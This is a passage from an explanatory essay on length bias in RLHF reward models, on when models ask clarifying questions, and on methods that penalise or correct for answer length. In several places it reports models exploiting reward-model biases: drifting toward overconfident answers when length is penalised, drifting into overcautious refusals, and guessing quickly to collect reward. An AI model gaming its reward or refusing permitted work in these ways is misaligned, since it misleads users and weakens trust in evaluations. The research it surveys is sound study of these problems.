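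Length-controlled evaluation tries to correct the win rate rather than the judge. A statistical model estimates how much the difference in length contributed to the judge's choices, then calculates the win rate expected if both models' answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the statistical model attributes 0.30 of that lead to length. The remaining 0.11 or so corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

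Correcting for length can change how two models compare. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used AlpacaEval to compare two models trained with different rewards. One won 28.5% of its comparisons with a reference model, but only 19.0% after length control. The other, whose answers were a little over half as long, rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, so its lead grew from about four points to eighteen.

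Fein and colleagues point out that the correction estimates a single effect of length across many questions, although length may matter more for some than others. It also can't show why longer answers won. If a model writes longer answers because it explains things more fully, length control may score it too low.

### Telling merit from padding

A long answer can be better than a short one because it contains more information. A reader who asks how to prepare for a job interview may want six suggestions, and an answer with two is worse even if it is better written. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability and information mass, the amount of information an answer contains. More information usually takes more words, so a reward model that ignored everything associated with length would also ignore part of what makes answers good.

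For that reason, a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias. Better evidence comes from changing length while holding content fixed, as Soumik did with the padded pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut off partway, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, including the two that had shown no preference for padding. This suggests that a judge can favour more complete answers without favouring length itself.

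Kim and colleagues used a larger sample to estimate how often length decides a preference. They took 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, had a language model rewrite the answers at different lengths with the same meaning, and scored the rewrites with a reward model. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the original ranking, which happened in 47% of pairs. In the other 53%, the ranking mostly stayed the same when the lengths changed, which suggests that it depended on content. The sample contains no pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, so 47% is not the share of all preferences that depend on length. The figure also comes from a single reward model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

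Neither experiment asked people what they thought of the rewritten answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did so in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which tested wordiness, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model exaggerate one feature in each answer, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and 0.36 with a reward model's preferences, so people slightly disliked what the reward model liked. These averages don't show how people felt about length in particular, but length was one of the two features on which language models used as judges differed most from people.

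It is hard to change only the length of an answer. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes 41 words of stilted prose, which add that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. A person may prefer the longer version for its extra facts or dislike it for its style. Rewrites therefore need a separate check that the information has stayed the same, and Kim and colleagues tried to do this with a classifier trained for the purpose.

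Even a perfect rewrite doesn't settle how much to value brevity. When two answers have equally good content, Kim and colleagues' rules for diagnosing bias count a preference for the longer one as a sign of length bias and a preference for the shorter one as implausible. But someone in a hurry might sensibly prefer the shorter one, since the same information in half the words takes about half as long to read.

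## Length in turns and length in tokens

A system can end conversations too soon, as the telephone systems did, and also write too much, as chatbots do, because turns and tokens are separate measures of length. The telephone designers penalised turns, whereas reward models tend to give higher scores to responses with more tokens.

### Four responses to one request

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives "recommend a laptop" as an example of a request with a clear goal but missing details, such as the budget and what the laptop is for. A system can answer at once or ask for these details first, and its replies can be short or long.

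| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Names one mid-priced laptop in a sentence | Compares eight laptops for students, gamers and film editors |
| Asks first | Asks about the budget, then about the use, then names one laptop | Asks the same two questions, each after several paragraphs about processors and screens |

Two systems might answer a request for a laptop without finding out the user's budget, one by naming a single model in a sentence and the other by comparing eight. A badly trained restaurant system resembles the first, and a wordy chatbot resembles the second. The comparison may be long because the system didn't ask what the user needs, so it has to cover students, gamers and film editors.

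Suppose each short question takes 15 tokens, the short recommendation 50 and the long comparison 800. Asking two questions and then recommending a laptop takes three turns and 80 tokens, while the comparison takes one turn and 800 tokens. The comparison therefore gets a smaller penalty if turns are counted and a larger one if tokens are counted. A turn penalty could make a chatbot wordier, because a system penalised for turns but not for tokens does best by putting as much as possible into each reply.

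### How scoring one reply at a time discourages questions

The usual RLHF set-up has no turn penalty, but it can have the same effect because the reward model scores a single reply and the episode ends there. Suppose it gives 0.2 to a clarifying question about the laptop, 0.6 to an immediate guess, and 0.9 to the informed answer that would follow the question. The model learns to guess if the trainer uses the question's own score, and to ask if the trainer uses the score of the answer that follows.

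| What the trainer rewards | Ask, then answer | Guess at once |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply alone | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| The mean of the replies | 0.55 | **0.6** |
| The sum of the replies | **1.1** | 0.6 |
| The final answer | **0.9** | 0.6 |

When each reply is scored separately, the model may also train on the informed answer, as its own episode whose prompt includes the question and the user's response. But the question gets no credit for the 0.9 it made possible, as if the discount factor were zero.

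Averaging over the conversation gives the question some credit, but not enough. It lowers the value of asking from 0.9 to 0.55, which is equivalent to a turn penalty of 0.35 and outweighs the 0.3 by which the question improved the answer. If the scores were probabilities of success, this penalty would be seven times the restaurant system's exchange rate of 1/20. Adding the scores favours asking, but it also rewards stalling: five pointless questions followed by the same guess would earn 1.6. Rewarding only the final answer avoids both problems, although it does not penalise additional questions.

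The guess scores only 0.4 higher than the question, but a lead of about that size nearly eliminated short answers in the earlier calculation for ideal training. A model could therefore almost entirely stop asking questions, even though 40% of raters preferred the question.

The hidden turn penalty exists only if a clarifying question scores lower than a guess. If raters thought ahead and rewarded good questions, reply-by-reply scoring could encourage them. A length bias would work against this, because clarifying questions are usually short. A reward model that favours longer replies could therefore reduce the number of turns, and the same bias could make a chatbot both wordy and as hasty as the telephone systems. This follows from how the scoring works, but experiments still need to measure how much it matters in practice.

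### How often models ask

Models very rarely ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues built a test called VagueBench from real queries to a commercial AI assistant. They started with queries that contained everything needed for a good answer and removed information in two steps. For example, one query was "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first step changed "summarize" to "work on" but kept the format and focus. The second step left only "Help me work on this article".

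The test used 250 queries of each kind on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When only the user's intent was vague, the models asked a question in 0.8% to 8.8% of cases. When most of the details were missing too, they asked in 1.2% to 10.8%. Larger models were not consistently better.

Some of the missing questions may not have been needed. A request for five bullet points on an article's economic implications is almost certainly a request for a summary. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of a sample of these queries called for a question, but they could see the complete originals and so knew what was missing. The classification also counts a reply as an answer if it makes recommendations and then asks whether the user has other preferences. The results therefore show only how rarely models ask before answering.

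A simple instruction changed this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues told one model, Qwen3.5-27B, that it could ask a question when it thought one necessary. Its rate of asking rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on queries with a vague intent and from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest ones. Unfortunately, it also asked about 42.8% of the complete queries, which was more often than for those with a vague intent. The model could ask questions, but the instruction did not teach it when they were useful. (DialogGRPO, the training method published with the benchmark, deals with that problem.)

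### Answers that are both too early and too long

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a user gives an instruction bit by bit. It split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. One maths problem became "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages giving the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model could answer, ask a question or discuss the task at any point.

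All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across turns than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100. Rewording during the split explains little of the drop, because models given all the pieces together as a list kept about 95% of their original performance. The models also became much less consistent, with an average gap of about 50 points between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction.

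Answering too early seems to be part of the reason. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average if the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models mostly answered on the first turn, so there was no useful comparison. The gap may overstate the benefit of waiting, because the models chose when to answer and may have waited more often on problems they could solve. A correct answer also ended the simulated conversation, so a first attempt may have counted as late because it was right and nothing followed it.

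A further test gives better evidence that the earlier turns do harm. At the end of the conversation, the user restated every piece of information in one message and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the restatement, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start. The final message contained all the necessary information, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier turns, which included the model's own wrong answers.

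In four tasks, the final attempts were also 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Laban and colleagues measured only the answer itself, such as the database query, and excluded any explanation around it. In three of these tasks, the first attempt was about the normal length and later ones became longer, which suggests that the models kept adding to a faulty answer when they should have started again. The same conversation could therefore contain both a premature answer and an overlong one, which is hard to explain if haste and wordiness are opposites.

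Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It adds a second component that rewrites ambiguous messages as explicit instructions before the assistant receives them. This might reduce the number of questions the assistant needs to ask, but rewriting can't recover a laptop budget the user has never mentioned.

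### When models stop asking

A model that asks questions still has to judge when it knows enough to answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems in which they knew exactly how much information was missing. In the logic problems, a model receives rules and a few facts about a person called Alice, and has to work out whether another statement about her is true. It can ask about one attribute per turn before answering.

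Models almost always detected that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. With two facts missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. With three missing, behaviour differed widely between models.

| Model | Gathered enough information | Kept asking after that | Average turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 81.5% | 4.7 | 97.3% |
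| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5% | 27.0% | 2.8 | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 23.3% | 3.7 | 61.8% |

GPT-5 nearly always gathered enough information but usually asked more than it needed to. Gemini-3-Flash often stopped too early, but it answered correctly much more often than it had enough information to do so. The statement about Alice is either true or false, so a blind guess is right about half the time. If Gemini-3-Flash guessed in the 59.5% of cases where it lacked information, its accuracy would be about 70%, close to the actual figure. Rewarding only the final answer would therefore also reward many lucky guesses.

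Huang and colleagues also varied the number of turns, telling models how many they had and how many questions they could ask in each. In the logic problems and in a set about gene regulation, models generally gathered enough information more often when they had more turns. Spreading the same number of questions over more turns often worked better than asking several together. This makes sense because one answer can guide the next question. For example, a question about software is useful if the user wants the laptop for editing video, but pointless if they only read email. Questions sent together in one long message can't be adapted to the user's answers, so extra tokens are a poor substitute for extra turns.

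More turns did not always help. On some maths problems, models limited to one question per turn often stopped early and guessed. Mentioning a budget can also change when a model stops, so the main experiments did not mention one.

In another test with three facts missing, a program rejected any answer given before the third question. Qwen3-30B still had to choose its own questions, but the share of problems in which it gathered enough information rose from 27.5% to 53.2%. GPT-5-mini, which already did well, showed no significant change. Some of Qwen3-30B's failures therefore came from stopping too soon, although each rejection also signaled that something was still missing.

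These results are consistent with the low rates of asking in VagueBench, because the logic prompts included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient and an instruction to ask questions. Ordinary users don't usually provide either. GPT-5's thoroughness here shows that it can keep asking when told to, but is little evidence of whether it would ask questions if a user wanted a laptop.

### Whether training removes the questions

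VagueBench and the experiments by Laban and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether training made the models stop asking. Zhang and colleagues blame the later stages of training, which mostly reward direct answers, and argue that their prompt revealed a suppressed ability. But an instruction to ask would also work on a model that had never tended to ask. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the same model before and after training.

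*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the replies of two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on maths problems with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The replies came from conversations that began with an incomplete problem. After training, the models gave direct answers more often and asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty less often.

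The reward explains why this can happen. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a complete problem, of which four are correct, three are wrong and one is a clarifying question. The average reward is 0.5 and the question earns 0, so the update makes it less likely, as it does the wrong answers. That is reasonable when every training problem is complete, because the question is unnecessary. The model then carries the habit of not asking over to problems where a question is needed.

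Wang and colleagues' proposed alternative, ICPO, mixes in problems from which another model has removed one or two conditions. Any reply to these problems that doesn't attempt an answer earns a reward of 1, whether it asks, discusses, hedges or refuses. This raised the share of such replies by 93%.

| Accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces | Before training | Standard training | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
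| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

Standard training made the models more likely to answer too early but still improved their accuracy in conversation, probably because they became better at maths. ICPO improved accuracy further. Wang and colleagues describe the average improvement as 75% over standard training, but that figure matches the improvement over the untrained models. The gains over standard training are 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. Like Laban and colleagues, they found that conversations went better when the first answer came later. Their simulation follows the same design, so a correct first answer may count as late for the same reason.

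Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that a model has reason to attempt an answer on every turn if only correct answers are rewarded. They trained a model on whole conversations and rewarded it for abstaining in those that withheld information needed for the answer. The rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%, and performance when instructions arrived in pieces rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. They also made the conversations gradually longer during training, so the reward for abstaining may not explain all of the improvement. A model that abstains without saying what is missing still leaves the user to work out what to add.

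The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that one kind of training can reduce clarifying questions. But it covers only mathematics and two small models, both already instruction-trained, and the reward was a check for correctness, not a model of human preferences. RLHF also scores a single reply and gives no credit for what follows, which is the feature that matters in the calculation, so the same effect is plausible there. The ICPO experiment doesn't test that, and it can't show how much of the lack of clarifying questions in a model such as GPT-5.4 comes from training.

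### When a quick guess is better

Asking more often would not always help. A user who asks for a laptop may prefer to see a reasonable suggestion and reply "cheaper, please" rather than answer questions first. People also don't always know what they want until they see some options. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a shopper's preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, but their simulated user has fixed preferences from the start and reveals them only when asked, so a guess can't help it discover what it wants. The researchers didn't ask real users in any of these experiments whether they would have preferred a question or a guess.

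Whether to guess or ask a question first depends partly on the length of the answer. Suppose a user reads 240 words a minute, needs 20 seconds to read and answer a question, and needs 15 seconds to type a correction. A guess suits 60% of users, and the rest get a good answer after one correction. If answers are 300 words long, asking first takes 95 seconds and guessing first takes an average of 111. If answers are 60 words long, asking takes 35 seconds and guessing takes an average of 27. The two approaches take the same time on average when answers are 140 words long.

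A user can reject a short guess quickly, but needs over a minute to read a long one and say that it missed the point. Clarifying questions are therefore more useful when answers are long, and a chatbot that learned to write shorter answers could reasonably ask fewer of them. The choice also depends on how likely the guess is to be right. If it suited 90% of users, guessing would be quicker than asking whenever the answer was shorter than 740 words.

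The calculation assumes that a correction works as well as an answer to a question. For the models Laban and colleagues tested, it often didn't, because they kept building on earlier mistakes. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may recover better. The user also has to notice that the guess was wrong. A price above the budget is obvious, but someone new to laptops may not realise that the suggested laptop can't run the software they need for work. Asking about the software is then worth the extra turn, even if asking about the price isn't.

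## Correcting for length in preference-based training

A developer whose chatbot writes too much can penalize it for each token, as the restaurant system's designers penalized each turn. The penalty can cause a version of the telephone systems' fault, in which the chatbot shortens its answers by leaving out what the user needed. The risk depends on how the developer combines the penalty with the quality score.

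### Subtracting a charge for length

The simplest correction is

corrected reward = quality − w × length

Suppose a good answer has quality 0.9 and length 1, and a poor one has quality 0.5 and length 0.2. If the corrected reward is quality minus w times length, their rewards are 0.9 − w and 0.5 − 0.2w, which are equal at w = 0.5. With any larger w, the poor answer wins. Once w passes 2.5, an empty reply with quality 0 and length 0 beats both, which is equivalent to a dialogue system ending the call immediately.

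Choosing a small w may not be enough. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) analyses subtraction in training that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

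Suppose the prompt is a hard maths problem and every answer in the group is wrong. The quality scores are all 0, so the rewards differ only because of length, and the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. The size of w no longer matters, because it scales both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation they are divided by. A tiny penalty therefore pushes the model towards short wrong answers as hard as a large one, much as the trip-booking agents learned to fail fast. When Li and colleagues trained with several weights, answers shortened rapidly under all of them and quality fell. The length penalties that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023 had also mostly failed.

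For maths and code, developers can penalise length only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer then gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, so the model gains nothing by shortening it. But the way the penalty is calculated can still cause problems. One such method, by Arora and Zanette, measures each answer's length against the spread of lengths in its group. Lengths hardly vary on easy problems, so a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. In a test by Li and colleagues, a small model trained this way scored 76.0 or 60.5 on a set of 500 maths problems, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 87.2 when trained without correction. Asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, it wrote one garbled line of working and a wrong answer.

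Answers to open-ended questions can't be divided cleanly into correct and incorrect, so Li and colleagues tried penalizing length only when an answer's quality score reached a cutoff. Every cutoff they tried gave lower quality than training without a length correction, and answers became shorter than the starting model's. A cutoff makes the reward drop suddenly at that score. If the cutoff is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2, an answer with quality 0.79 gets a reward of 0.79, while a slightly better one with quality 0.80 gets 0.60.

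### Dividing by length

Division avoids the sudden drop:

corrected reward = quality / (1 + w × length)

The good answer from the first example now scores 0.9/(1 + w) and the poor one 0.5/(1 + 0.2w). The poor one overtakes at w = 1.25 instead of 0.5, so division leaves more room for error in choosing w but doesn't remove the problem. A shorter answer will win at some weight if it has more quality per unit of length, and here the poor answer has 2.5 while the good one has 0.9. An answer with quality 0.15 and length 0.2 has 0.75, so it never overtakes the good one. An empty reply scores 0 at any weight, so it can't beat an answer with positive quality.

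The method needs a quality score with a meaningful zero, which reward models don't provide. Adding 100 to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged, but with qualities of 100.9 and 100.5, the poor answer overtakes the better one at a weight of only 0.005. Negative scores reverse the correction, so lengthening a bad answer raises its reward. With w = 1, an answer of quality −1 scores −0.5 at length 1 and −0.25 at length 3.

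Li and colleagues' own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, divides by relative length:

corrected reward = quality / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The method compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so the model isn't penalized when a question needs a long answer. To keep quality positive, it converts an answer's lead over a reference answer to a number between 0 and 1, using the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula.

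To choose α, they looked for the largest value at which, in at least 99.9% of groups, an answer with the group's highest quality and average length would still score at least the group's average. This gave 0.33 for maths and code, but they used only 0.00133 for chat.

The chat experiments used two models trained against a recent reward model. In Arena-Hard, as in AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to a set of prompts. The AlpacaEval scores below are adjusted for length, but the Arena-Hard scores are not.

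| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Uncorrected training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Uncorrected training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Uncorrected training doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. GR³ kept them at almost exactly their original length and still raised the score more than uncorrected training did. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain GR³'s larger gain, because it would have favoured uncorrected training. For the smaller model, uncorrected training lowered the length-adjusted score, which suggests that much of its apparent progress on Arena-Hard came from length.

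The S-shaped curve probably explains why an α as small as 0.00133 has an effect. Early in training, when an answer is about as good as the reference, a one-point rise in the reward model's score lifts quality from 0.50 to 0.73. The penalty for tripling the answer's length, from half the group's average to one and a half times the average, is less than 0.001. Once answers are six points ahead of the reference, the curve is nearly flat, so another point adds only 0.0016, close to the 0.0013 penalty for the same tripling. Length therefore starts to matter when there is little quality left to gain, at least by the reward model's measure. The training curves fit this explanation, since answers first grew longer and then shrank.

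In maths, where a program checked the answers, GR³ raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, from 52.4 to 60.1 and cut its average response length from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Training without the length correction reached 57.1 with an average of 11,079 tokens. Li and colleagues also tested four models that other teams had trained from the same starting model to reason more briefly. All four scored below the starting model, at 47.9 to 51.7. Penalising length had made them stop reasoning too soon on problems they might have solved.

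### Letting quality decide which answers to encourage

GR³ can still discourage a good answer. If every answer in a group is equally good, their average advantage is zero, so the longer ones must have a negative advantage however small α is. Li and colleagues prove this and leave such groups out of training. They still train on groups in which nearly all the answers are equally good, which have the same problem.

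*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) introduces QGLAS, a method that first computes each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to positive-advantage answers that are shorter than the average length of all positive-advantage answers. It subtracts nothing from long answers and does not average the advantages again, so no answer changes from encouraged to discouraged or the reverse.

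An invented group of four answers shows the difference. To keep the numbers simple, the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Advantage from quality alone | With GR³ (α = 0.3) | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 400 | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| B | 0.88 | 200 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| C | 0.65 | 100 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.42 | 300 | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

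Answer C is worse than average but very short. GR³ gives it a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely. QGLAS leaves its advantage at −0.06. Both methods favour B over A, which is reasonable because B is almost as good and half as long.

The size of the QGLAS bonus depends on how much the favoured answers differ in quality. With Weng and colleagues' main settings, its maximum is

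0.6 × (spread of quality in the whole group) − 0.3 × (spread among the favoured answers)

The spread in the whole group is measured from the 25th percentile to the best answer, so one terrible answer doesn't inflate it. An answer gets the full bonus if it is at least 50% shorter than the average length of the favoured answers. B is a third shorter, so it gets two thirds of the maximum of 0.18, or 0.12. If B's quality were only 0.75, its bonus would fall to 0.09 and A would stay ahead, 0.22 to 0.16.

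QGLAS can therefore change the order of two good answers, but it rarely does so when one is clearly better. With a learned reward model, it reversed 12.3% of pairs in the quintile with the smallest quality differences and none in the quintile with the largest.

Weng and colleagues compared the methods on instruction following, difficult open questions and creative writing. Training Qwen3-4B for quality alone raised its average score from 20.5 to 32.0, with 4,207 tokens per response, including the model's reasoning. QGLAS scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens, and GR³ scored 29.2 with 2,824. QGLAS therefore kept the whole improvement, and GR³ kept about three quarters of it. The gap between the two methods appeared in all three repeated runs. On a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the improvement and GR³ kept 70.2%.

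These results may be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that GR³ does not reduce quality, because training had lengthened responses by different amounts in the two studies. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, uncorrected training had doubled the length of answers, and GR³ mostly prevented that growth. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, training for quality had lengthened responses by only 11%, so cutting them by a third made them 25% shorter than the starting model's. There was probably less padding to remove. At its mildest setting, GR³ kept 94% of the improvement in quality, with responses 17% shorter than those of the model trained for quality alone.

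Weng and colleagues also applied GR³ to stored groups of answers to check how often it switches an answer between encouraged and discouraged. It switched 11.7% of answers when quality was a graded score, but 0.3% when they reduced the same scores to pass or fail. This explains how a correction can work well in maths and less well in chat, where many answers are close to the average and a small change in reward can move them across it.

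Preventing these reversals helped but wasn't enough. GR³ kept 87% of the improvement instead of 75% when Weng and colleagues ignored every answer whose advantage had changed sign during training. A version of QGLAS with a bonus of fixed strength never reverses a sign either, yet it kept only 82%. Adjusting the bonus to differences in quality therefore seems to matter as well.

### Repairing the reward model

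GR³ and QGLAS take the quality score as given. If the score itself favours long answers, a developer can try to remove that preference from the reward model before training the chatbot.

Correcting for length can also make answers curt, even without a per-token penalty. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. A language model trained with the resulting reward model wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained with the uncorrected reward model. It preferred the uncorrected model's answers 45% of the time and the balanced model's 25% of the time, with the rest tied.

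Bu and colleagues argue that balancing goes too far because some questions deserve long answers. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model has three parts:

reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × (length score)

Training pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to. Another part of the network reads the prompt and sets the weight. The comparison below includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates the two scores in a similar way but discards the length score.

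| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Weight set by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The adaptive reward model was the only corrected one that matched human judgments more often than the uncorrected model did, and the gain was small. The language model trained on it won 37% of comparisons with the one trained on the uncorrected model and lost 28%. With two other base models and on Stack Exchange questions, the adaptive version was more accurate than the other corrections but slightly less accurate than no correction at all.

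It is also hard to tell whether the weight tracks how much a question needs a long answer. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer of its two answers, but those people may have chosen it because it was better. In a separate check on four categories of Reddit questions, the adaptive model's reliance on length followed people's more closely than ODIN's did.

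Like the success bonuses that Ultes and colleagues chose for each dialogue task, the weight allows more length where it helps more. But the bonuses came from success rates, which a simulator could check against the caller's goal, while the weight for a prompt comes from the same preferences that contain the length bias. If raters give undeserved credit to long answers about legal problems, the reward model will learn that legal questions call for length.

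Kim and colleagues get their information about quality by editing answers. They reuse the rewrites from their test for length bias. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but switches to B once A is rewritten at B's length, they add the rewritten pair to the training data with B as the winner. They also make a worse version of A at the same length, for example by removing details or changing facts, and label the original as the winner. The label in this second kind of pair doesn't depend on anyone's taste, because one answer was deliberately made worse. The final set had about 412,000 pairs.

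The language model trained with this reward model won 37.2% of its length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval. ODIN, which Kim and colleagues rebuilt on the same base model, produced answers of about the same length but won only 12.2%, so short answers alone don't explain the higher win rate.

The tests of the reward model itself are less encouraging. On pairs where people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, it agreed with them 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9%, and on a general test it scored 50.6%. The strong preference for length had gone, but by these measures the reward model was no better than chance at picking the better answer. It is unclear why it still trained a better chatbot.

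A correction can also appear to remove length bias while making it worse. Post-hoc calibration estimates the average score for each length and subtracts it, without retraining the reward model. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to everyday instructions. But a chatbot in training chooses between answers to the same prompt, so they also measured the correlation within each prompt. It became stronger in three of the four newer reward models, now in favour of short answers. On maths questions, it became stronger in all four, in favour of long answers. Calibration also lowered the AllenAI reward model's accuracy when picking the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

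A likely reason is that the average score at each length partly reflects differences between prompts. Subtracting that average penalises length within a prompt, where there may have been little bias. A method from Fein and colleagues worked better. It removes the direction in the reward model's internal activity that encodes length. On everyday instructions, this moved the correlation between length and score within prompts towards zero for all five reward models, and four of them then selected better answers.

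### What changes when length is penalised

Even when a correction shortens answers as planned, the trained model may change in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues call one such outcome reward bias substitution, in which training stops exploiting the reward model's preference for length and exploits some other preference instead.

The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the reward model's score minus a penalty of w for every 100 tokens. It used w values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. The trained models then answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated the probability that each answer was right.

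| | w = 0 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct trivia answers | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. With the larger penalty, the models were less accurate and slightly more confident. They also became worse at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. Training without a penalty barely affected confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and the models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user challenged it did not change beyond the margin of error.

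Lamparth and colleagues suggest that training began to push the models toward confidence instead of length. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, and other studies have found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Dropping such a phrase therefore raises the reward in two ways, by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. They did not check directly whether more of the trained models' reward came from confidence.

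Confidence can be only part of the explanation, because it rose by four points while accuracy fell by fifteen. Leaving out caveats shouldn't make a model get more trivia questions wrong. The penalty may have damaged the model in some more general way that the multiple-choice test didn't detect. The penalty was large at w = 8, where the 34 tokens saved are worth 2.7 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons. The damage also varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

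Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a length penalty had a different side effect. The models drifted into overcautious refusals. A penalty could plausibly encourage refusals because they are also short, but overcaution is almost the opposite of overconfidence. Developers would have difficulty predicting which side effect they will get.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified case in which features of answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a developer removes the reward for length, then after ideal training

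change in true quality = −(weight removed) × (covariance of length and quality) / λ

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The covariance is the one in the starting model's own answers. If that model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes the trained model worse. If its longer answers tend to be worse, the same repair makes it better. A similar formula with confidence in place of quality gives the side effect on confidence. The reward model and its test scores are identical in every case, because a fixed set of test answers contains no information about how the starting model writes.

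The remedy is to train a model, or at least select answers, with the corrected reward, and then measure both quality and features the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They surveyed 30 published works on reward-model biases, and none reported enough to show that one bias had disappeared without another replacing it.

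### When quality counts as secured

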